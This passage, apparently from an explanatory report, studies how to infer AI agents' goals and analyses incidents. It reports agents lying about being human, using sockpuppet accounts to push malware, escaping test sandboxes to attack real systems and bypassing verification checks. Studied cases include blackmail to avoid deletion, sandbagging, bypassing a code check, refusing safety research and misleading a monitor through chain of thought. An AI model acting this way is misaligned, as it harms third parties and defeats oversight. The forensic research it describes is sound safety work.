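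The score also grows with the number of decisions, so ten separate choices by the 80% mouse would give 1.93. Similarly, one successful retry by an agent is weak evidence of a goal, while a long series of changes, each suited to a new obstacle, is much stronger evidence.

The difficulty of the goal also matters, because an agent that reaches an easy goal gives little evidence that it was aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of agents that behaved perfectly in a small grid world with a cliff. The agents' scores fell as the target area was enlarged, because more ways of behaving would have reached it.

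The measure is difficult to apply to a real agent. The observer has to test other ways of behaving in the same environment, so a log of one run isn't enough. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system whose behaviour is fully predictable is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

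This dependence on the observer is the main objection in Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger, and its run is consistent with each of these goals. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

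Experiments can partly test what goal a behaviour serves. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, an observer can replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still runs to it. No finite set of such tests will identify the goal completely, but each can rule out some candidates, and together they can show which of two proposed goals predicts the mouse's behaviour better.

Another example is more troubling. In a maze with no cheese, nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any, so its MEG score is zero however hard it searches. Scheffler's empty mousehole presents the same problem. Agents get into the same position when they have false beliefs. The agent that misread "sudo: not found" kept trying to get around a permission restriction that didn't exist. Many of its steps were pointless, but they made sense given what it had concluded.

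One solution is to judge behaviour against the agent's own picture of its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grid mazes. The researchers decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. As with planned rhymes, decoding information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, but this approach could in principle show that an agent is searching for something that isn't there.

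### How stable an assigned goal is

A goal organizes an agent's behaviour for long only if the agent keeps pursuing it despite distractions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Each available stock served one aim at the expense of the other. News articles and emails from colleagues and investors then pushed the agent towards the opposite aim, without ordering it to change.

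The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget the agent put into the right stocks under pressure than without it. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 over 30 trading quarters. When the goal was to reduce emissions, they drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

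Agents did worse in another version, where they had to maximize profits for 2 to 64 quarters as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch to cutting them. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted from the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly, but after the longest first phase, and under pressure from messages, it failed to sell many of its old stocks.

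To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they kept the portfolio but erased the record of how the agent had built it, the drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. The agents seem to have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier trades, which is the momentum effect.

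Newer models drift less, but some continue drift that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test under pressure with a stronger prompt and found almost no drift in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

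In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt as if the instruction had been to reduce emissions from the start. The GPT and Gemini models switched to reducing emissions immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Claude with extended reasoning usually switched.

The models that carried on were pursuing a goal that their current instructions no longer contained. They may have been continuing a pattern or giving more weight to the earlier conversation than to the new prompt. Someone who saw only their trades and the pressure against them would find them admirably persistent. An observer can distinguish persistence in a course of action from persistence towards the assigned goal only by varying the two separately.

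### What models choose to pursue

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the goal, but Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let models choose from a short list. In each round of an alchemy game, the player picks one of six potions and then guesses which ingredients to add and in what order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contain clues to others. After 144 rounds, players take a surprise test on all the potions. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each run 50 times.

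People moved between potions, working out recipes and then practising them. On average, they guessed right in 40% of the learning rounds and 64% of the test rounds on the same potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while learning but much worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and keep using it. Those two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose the easy potions more often than people did.

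Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like people in several respects. It chose easy potions about as often as they did and practised recipes in cycles, and its test scores were nearly perfect. But it and two other models favoured whichever potion came first on the list. Choosing by position suggests a bias in how a model handles options rather than a preference for an outcome.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated use of one recipe as reward hacking, which means exploiting an easy source of positive feedback. That label may be unfair, because repeating one recipe is a sensible way to brew potions and nobody told the models to learn them all. But the people in the study explored without being told to. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step improved its test results somewhat but left its choice of potions mostly unchanged.

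The models also varied less from run to run than people did from one another. This is less surprising, since 50 runs of one model are more like one person playing 50 times than like 50 different people. Because the game required the player to pick a goal every round, it shows which options models favour when asked to choose, but not whether they would set goals without being asked.

### Assigned, instrumental and lasting goals

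An assigned goal, such as fixing the renewal dates, comes from the prompt and normally disappears with the rest of the context when the job ends. An agent adopts an instrumental goal in order to achieve something else, as when it seeks permission to write to a folder so that it can save a file. A lasting goal carries over between tasks, including those whose prompts never mention it. Since a model's weights are fixed in ordinary use, a lasting goal has to come from training or from notes that the agent keeps between jobs.

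An agent's behaviour within one task often doesn't show whether it pursues a goal for its own sake or as a means to another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent will score at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for pursuing the step as for pursuing the outcome. For example, an agent that can publish a page only with a manager's approval will seem at least as intent on getting approval as on publishing, so its determination to get approval isn't evidence that it values approval for its own sake.

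A better test is to remove the reason for a step and see whether the agent still takes it. In one of their mazes, Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between the agent and the goal, so the agent needed a key. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

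In most runs, the agent went for the key only when it needed it, as we would expect of an instrumental goal. In the others, the key seems to have attracted the agent even though it was no longer useful. The system prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have suggested that the key mattered, and the text about games in the model's training data probably described many useful keys. Psychologists use a similar test to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, because a habit tends to continue after its outcome has lost its value.

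Adaptation after failure is informative mainly because agents with different goals can behave alike until they meet an obstacle. While a coding agent's edits are working, it takes much the same steps whether its goal is to produce a correct program or to pass the tests. If a test fails and the code is hard to fix, an agent with the first goal keeps working on the code, whereas one with the second might change the test. The agent's choice of what to try next is therefore better evidence about its goal than the fact that it tries again.

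If an agent keeps finding suitable ways round new obstacles, its behaviour is probably organized around some outcome in that task, either the assigned goal or a means to it. This is weaker evidence of goals beyond the task. Researchers can only tell whether the outcome is just a means by removing the need for it and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. To find a lasting goal, they have to look for the same outcome across unrelated tasks, preferably ones where pursuing it makes the assigned job harder. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in prompts, so their results don't show how stable a goal acquired in training would be.

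The same tests apply to an agent that claims to be human after a website turns it away. If the agent stops claiming this when the website accepts automated visitors, the claim was probably a means of getting in. If it also claims to be human in tasks where this gains it nothing, it could be repeating a habit learned from text written by people, or it could have a lasting goal of passing as human. We can't tell which explanation is right from the original failure and retry alone.

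## Models that try to appear human

A language model may appear human because someone told it to, because people wrote the text it learned from, or because appearing human helps with another task, such as getting an account on a website that blocks bots. The same words can have any of these causes. For example, "I'm at home with the kids today" could be part of a role a company assigned, a habit picked up from parents' posts, or an attempt to win someone's trust.

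Appearing human gives much evidence about a model's goals only when the model does it to achieve something else. A model that plays a person on request shows that it follows instructions, and one that appears human out of habit would do so whether or not it achieved anything. These reasons can combine, as when a company gives its chatbot a human name and the model adds a home town and two children that nobody asked for.

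### Playing a person on request

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran this game with recent models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose which was the person. The 284 participants, who were students and people recruited online, played about 1,000 games.

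The table shows how often judges chose each program over the real person. A judge who can't tell them apart will choose the program half the time.

| Program | Instructions | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | With persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% |

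With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did, to both the students and the online participants. Llama's 56% wasn't significantly different from 50%.

Jones and Bergen wrote the persona, a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. But even the prompts without a persona told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The experiment therefore compares more and less detailed instructions to seem human, and doesn't show what a model does without such instructions.

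GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it. Given only the goal of appearing human, it had to choose its own means, and it chose badly. It could evidently write like a convincing young person, since it did so when people told it to, but it didn't come up with that approach from the goal alone.

ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, is a useful control because it has no goal of passing as human. Judges still chose it as the human in almost a quarter of games, so a machine's success at seeming human depends on the judge's expectations as well as on what the machine does.

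Other versions of the test give different results. In *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* (2024), Jones and Bergen had each judge talk to only one partner for five minutes. GPT-4, also given a persona, passed as human 54% of the time, while real people did so 67% of the time. In *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues tried to follow Turing's own rules more closely and set no time limit. All but one of their participants identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. These results don't contradict each other, because GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and a longer conversation gives a judge more chances to catch a mistake. They suggest that "passes the Turing test" means little unless the model, prompt and conversation length are specified.

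Businesses also assign personas, usually for more benign reasons. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, a business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. When a customer-service bot signs its messages "Emma", whoever wrote its prompt can probably explain why.

### Habits from human text

Almost every "I" in a base model's training text refers to a person. After a question such as "Has anyone's child been through this programme?", the model is likely to continue with a parent's reply, because parents answer such questions online. Developers later train chat models to describe themselves as AI, but that training may not carry over to every setting.

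In April 2024, the Associated Press reported that a parent in a Facebook group for New York parents had asked about programmes for gifted children, and Meta's AI assistant had replied that it had a child in one. When group members challenged it, the assistant apologized and said that it was a language model with no children. It had no account to open and nobody to persuade. It also dropped the claim at the first objection, which would be odd if it were trying to seem human.

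In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The prompt told the model that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs would do the physical work. After about two weeks, the model described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a series of emails to the company's security staff.

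None of this helped the shop. The claims contradicted the prompt, confused customers and took up time. The address plainly came from text about a television programme. Anthropic couldn't say why the episode happened, but it looks more like a habit of continuing text as a person would than a plan.

Some claims are harder to classify as imitation or goal-directed behaviour. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat, although it had no laptop and no tool for running code. Programmers often write that they ran something on their own machine, so the claim could be pure imitation. But it also makes an answer more convincing. If graders preferred convincing answers during training, the model could have developed a habit of making such claims because they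 earned higher ratings.

Programs without any such training also answer as if they were human. In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), Gros, Li and Yu collected more than 2,500 ways to ask whether one is talking to a robot. They put such questions to Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Blender, a Facebook research chatbot that had learned from people's conversations. The systems often failed to confirm that they weren't human. In ordinary text, the answer to "Are you a robot?" is nearly always no, so a false answer is weak evidence of a goal on its own.

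### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of a model posing as a person to complete a task comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could gain resources and act on its own. During one task, the model encountered a CAPTCHA, a check that websites use to tell people from programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to ask for help.

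The worker asked the model, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The testers had the model reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and make up an excuse instead. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and that a vision impairment made it hard to see the images.

Many accounts of GPT-4's TaskRabbit test leave out the testers' role. GPT-4 couldn't operate a web browser, so a tester carried out its steps on the website, and the testers also suggested using TaskRabbit. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reviewed the fuller record in *Did GPT-4 Hire and Then Lie to a Task Rabbit Worker...?* (2023). She argued that the testers had prompted and guided the model much more than the system card's short summary implied, and that the model had acted far less independently than headlines suggested.

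Mitchell's criticism refutes the idea that GPT-4 worked out for itself that it should hire a human, but it is a weaker objection to the lie. The testers suggested the change of approach when the check blocked the task, whereas the model came up with the excuse about eyesight itself when the worker became suspicious. The excuse suited the obstacle unusually well, because it let the model deny being a robot and explain why a person would need help with pictures.

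Some of this behaviour could be habit, since people who hire someone on TaskRabbit are human and poor eyesight is a familiar reason for needing help with images. The model's written reasoning is evidence against that explanation, because it links the excuse to concealment before the model gives the excuse. But a chain of thought isn't a log of the computation, and this was one conversation. A better test would have repeated the conversation many times, with half of the workers saying beforehand that they were happy to work for robots.

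### Invented people in a software project

By 2026, agents could operate accounts and websites themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation on 25–28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

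That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with other models. These counts don't give reliable rates for each model, because the runs weren't independent. One agent publicly posted instructions for other agents on the same challenge to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

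That agent searched the open internet for words connected with its task and found an unrelated public software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that coincidental matches led the agent to treat two unconnected developers as legitimate targets. It set up an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed a change to the project that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. A maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts, would have to approve it.

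The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press for approval. AISI's technical report, as quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog (2026), describes a second account "masquerading as another human user endorsing" the change. The agent also emailed both maintainers under made-up names.

Another developer, unconnected with the test, warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this from its first account. According to a summary of its reasoning in a diagram from the technical report, which Willison reproduces, it would wait a few minutes before posting from its second account so that the comment would seem independent. From the second account, it claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". The agent also edited its earlier activity to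 look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the change.

The failure was the public warning, and the agent responded by better disguising what it was already doing. It had begun using false identities before anyone objected, so the invented people weren't a reaction to the warning. The timing of the second comment is more revealing, because a delay of a few minutes has no effect on the code and makes sense only as a way to influence what readers would conclude. The agent in the build example similarly chose its fix by predicting a colleague's reaction. Here, however, the evidence is a summary of the agent's reasoning, and no one tested whether the delay would disappear if readers were likely to respond differently.

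The agents didn't always present themselves as human. The main agent posed as people when writing to people, but the diagram shows it leaving a fake message from a bot for the next AI agent, claiming that the change already had approval. An agent that picks whatever identity is most likely to persuade the reader would produce this pattern, while a general habit of writing as a human would not.

AISI's setup made this easier than it would be in ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but they were also not told to stay on the simulated network or to leave real people alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

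In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI's description of the behaviour as "goal-directed deception" is disputed, and AISI is unsure when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, it was still trying to make them believe in a reviewer who didn't exist, but it may not have been willing to do that to people it knew were real.

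### An account that required a person

In the TaskRabbit and AISI cases, the agent had to convince a person. Often the obstacle is instead software that checks whether a user is human. Mythos 5 encountered such a check in a separate test, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July.

The task was again a hacking exercise, this time against a fictional company. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the internet open. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the hidden information. In the company's files, Mythos 5 found instructions telling employees to install a certain package (a bundle of ready-made code) from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed. The model decided to publish a malicious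 one under that name and wait for the company to install it.

Publishing on PyPI requires an account, and getting one took up most of the run. Anthropic later published a timeline of its 1,881 actions:

| Actions | What the model was doing |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reaches the real internet |
| 60–69 | Decides to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tries many email providers to get a PyPI account |
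| 300–560 | Looks for a phone number and briefly tries to get money |
| 1395–1450 | Publishes the package, which real machines install |
| 1456–1560 | Collects login details and uses them on a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Tries a second malicious package |

The model took more than 1,300 actions, about 70% of the run, between deciding to publish and first publishing. PyPI required an email address. The email providers the model tried first required a phone number, and the phone numbers it found cost money, which it tried and failed to get. It also repeatedly failed human-verification checks. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the check it faced while trying to get a PyPI account stumped it. The model eventually went back, found another way to register and published the package.

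Fifteen outside systems installed the package during the hour or so it was available. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of the systems leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

Nobody had told the model to register an account or to pass as a person. It sought the account in order to publish the package, which was meant to get login details that would lead to the hidden information. After each failure, it tried a different way to meet the same requirement, so the run shows both persistence and plasticity, over a much longer stretch than the repair of a single test.

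The PyPI run is weaker evidence than AISI's test that the model was trying to seem human. A verification check is a puzzle that software uses to block other software, and a model can attempt one much as it attempts a password field, without modelling what anyone believes about who is typing. The agent in AISI's test wrote to people as if it were a person and adjusted its timing to suit them. The published account of the PyPI run describes no comparable effort to convince a human reader. Anthropic also reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in this or the three other incidents the company investigated, whereas the agent in AISI's test edited its own record after someone challenged it.

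It is also unclear whether the model thought there was anyone to deceive. At action 81, it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be an unacceptable attack on real systems, then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

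In July, Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After running experiments on the transcript, it now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It describes Claude's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task and its behaviour as reckless. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, which is consistent with Claude treating the failed checks as obstacles in a hacking exercise.

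### OpenAI's agents and the robot check

Reports in September 2026 described a similar attempt by OpenAI's agents in July, when about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been working on a cybersecurity benchmark in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

The primary source is Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which engineers at a startup called Parse and several other researchers published on 25 September. During the attack, the agents stored pieces of programs in almost a million public web links. The investigators collected the links and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and messages from them. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material from its own investigation.

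At first, the agents could read web pages but couldn't submit anything to them. They tried to create new accounts on Hugging Face, where signing up requires passing a visual check meant to stop robots. *Swarm traces* reports that the agents tried to build software to solve the check. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, a copy of a New York Times article, adds that they ran another AI model in the attempt and that it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

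This uncertainty comes from the investigators' evidence. *I sistemi OpenAi hanno cercato aggirare il 'non sono un robot'* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, notes that the recovered data contain the programs that the agents prepared but not the results of running them. A program for solving a check shows that an agent expected or had met one, but not how many attempts had failed beforehand, what the agent changed after each, or how it reasoned about the check. OpenAI told the New York Times that it hadn't yet been able to review the report, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating.

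Some experts object to describing these agents as rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). He said this in July, two months before the robot check came to light, but it applies there too, since people set the benchmark. But none of the reports mentions anyone telling the agents to open accounts on Hugging Face or to get past a check for humans, and the New York Times describes their plans as having formed without human involvement.

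As in the PyPI run, the agents were apparently trying to get past software rather than influence a person's opinion. The attempt is therefore stronger evidence that they were determined to get an account than that they had any interest in being taken for human.

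## Experiments on what drove an agent's behaviour

Mythos 5 may have published its malicious package because it was determined to finish the exercise, because it was convinced that nothing it touched was real, or because it was continuing what it had been doing for hours. The record of its actions fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, investigators have to change part of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

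*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this kind of work model forensics. Its example is a company that catches its model deleting its own monitoring code. If the model was trying to speed up the system and misunderstood what the code was for, the company only needs a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them. If the model deleted the code to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger measures.

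The post calls a harmful act misalignment if the model knew it went against the user's intent and did it anyway, and a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. Habit fits neither category neatly, because a model repeating a familiar pattern may not be considering the user's intent at all.

### Alarming behaviour with innocent causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model's behaviour looked sinister until someone investigated. In one, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who were about to delete them, which looks like self-preservation. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. In another, DeepSeek-R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading documentation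 about what would happen if it scored too well. It had often taken the documentation as an instruction to underperform.

The cases in the post were chosen to show that innocent explanations are common, so they aren't evidence of how common they are. The 18% of runs in which Claude still blackmailed someone also need an explanation.

In one of the post's case studies, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a change to the project. The library already had many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the change. In 13% of runs, Kimi broke its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its chain of thought included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

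The investigators compared Kimi's behaviour with what each explanation predicted. Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never said that someone else in the same position could leave the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. The investigators also let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had done something wrong might choose a narrow review that missed the workaround, but Kimi was no more likely to choose one after cheating.

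The post concludes that Kimi was lazy and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment. The claim about laziness is well supported, but the claim about misalignment is weaker, because a model can know that the user would disapprove without trying to hide what it did. The post notes that Kimi may have recognized the test or found the choice of review confusing.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where the models had chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers systematically varied the aim of the research, the kind of work involved, whether it would alter the model doing the work, and whether that model worked alone. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Whether these two models refused depended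 mainly on the aim of the research, and they often refused to support aims such as making models less autonomous.

According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Anthropic looked into refusals similar to refusing to help reduce the autonomy of models, and found that the model may have taken the request for an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules. Without that finding, such a refusal might suggest that the model is protecting itself or its kind.

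Another weakness of simulated tests, which changing the scenario can't remove, is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of Souly and colleagues' cases that it might be in a test. The incidents of 2026 are valuable evidence partly because the models attacked real systems.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it said when asked

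In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the PyPI run and three other incidents in which its models broke into real systems. The methods were reading the chain of thought, questioning the model partway through the transcript, running resampling experiments, and examining the model's internal activity.

Researchers usually start by reading the chain of thought, because it suggests which explanations are worth testing. Anthropic claimed in July, based on such a reading, that Claude believed it was in a simulation, but has since withdrawn the claim as too strong.

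To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that its tool outputs came from real systems, Anthropic showed each output from the run separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. In its chain of thought during the run, the model clearly treated an output as real in only three cases, about 1% of actions. It described the outputs as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether they were real in the other 27%.

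So the model could recognize the signs of the real internet when it saw them out of context. The result favours the explanation that the model held a false belief, but kept it through what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what one is doing.

However, the comparison exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly about each output, while the model in the original run didn't have to comment on them. The copies also hadn't seen the original prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. That statement gave the original model some reason to treat a realistic website as an imitation.

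A chain of thought can also mislead its readers. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the PyPI transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's statements about a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

The second method is to cut off the transcript at some point, insert a question from a person and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package.

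The model was most likely to acknowledge possible harm just after it had chosen the plan. This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake from the start, and suggests that the model was pursuing the task at that stage. The later decline in acknowledgements looks more like momentum. The model's answers also changed abruptly when the program replaced the conversation with a summary. After the second replacement, it acknowledged possible harm about 40% of the time, so its answers depended heavily on what its context contained.

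Anthropic also challenged the model's answers. In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. When the model admitted some possibility of harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. These answers are consistent with a model that adjusts its stated beliefs to suit its actions, which again makes pursuit of the task or momentum a more likely explanation than a sincere false belief.

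The weakness of this method is that the wording of the question affects the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when it was told that its answer would stay private. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people. But the promise of privacy may also have suggested to the model that it had something to confess.

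### Replaying the run with different evidence

In a resampling experiment, investigators restart the model from a point in the recorded transcript, usually after editing the text, and count how often it repeats the behaviour. The method doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Its main weakness is that the earlier transcript stays the same, so a replay may continue bad behaviour that began before the edit. Anthropic also had to use another Claude model to simulate the tool outputs in longer replays.

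Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two early points: action 58, when it was exploring which systems it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. In some replays, the investigators added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, and in others they added signs of a simulation.

At action 67, signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went outside the intended environment in about 45% of replays whichever signs it saw. At action 58, that rate stayed between 74% and 89%. If a false belief that the target was not real had been driving these actions, weakening the belief should have made them less common. The result therefore favours pursuit of the task as the explanation. Momentum is a less likely explanation here, because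 the model had barely begun its plan.

A clearer statement had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and wasn't a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Mythos 5's belief about whether the systems were real therefore did affect its behaviour, but only once the evidence left no room for doubt. It carried on as long as it could tell itself that they might be simulated, and wasn't willing to attack them once it accepted that they were real. The replays in which it searched for a simulated registry suggest that it was still pursuing the task, by means it now considered acceptable. However, ordinary software rarely includes a line saying that it isn't a replica, so the model may have read this one as a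 warning from the people running the test.

### The momentum effect

To test for momentum, Anthropic started replays near points where the model had taken harmful actions and inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It kept the wording the same but changed the message's position.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped at once |
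|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken an instruction that it would otherwise have obeyed, which is the clearest evidence in the assessment for the momentum effect. If the model had ignored the rule because it was pursuing only the task, it should have done so wherever the rule appeared. The reminder should also have been equally informative three turns later if the model had misread everything as being in scope.

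In the recorded turns after an early reminder, the model carries on as if it had never seen the message, because those turns come from the original run. A program that continues text is likely to continue that pattern. Arike and colleagues found something similar with investment agents, whose drift stopped growing once the record of their earlier trades was gone. Anthropic saw the same pattern in two of its other incidents.

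Momentum also depends on the model. Given the PyPI transcript up to action 67, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always held back given the same transcript. The context alone therefore can't explain what Mythos 5 did. However, the newer models weren't always more cautious, as Opus 5 almost never held back on the transcript of another incident.

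### A model that stopped

That other incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet, spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system belonging to someone else. Eventually it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

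The replays are less reassuring than a first reading, which suggests that the model was mistaken but well-meaning. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions. The table shows how often it backed off with the original text and after various edits. For the last three rows, the investigators wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning.

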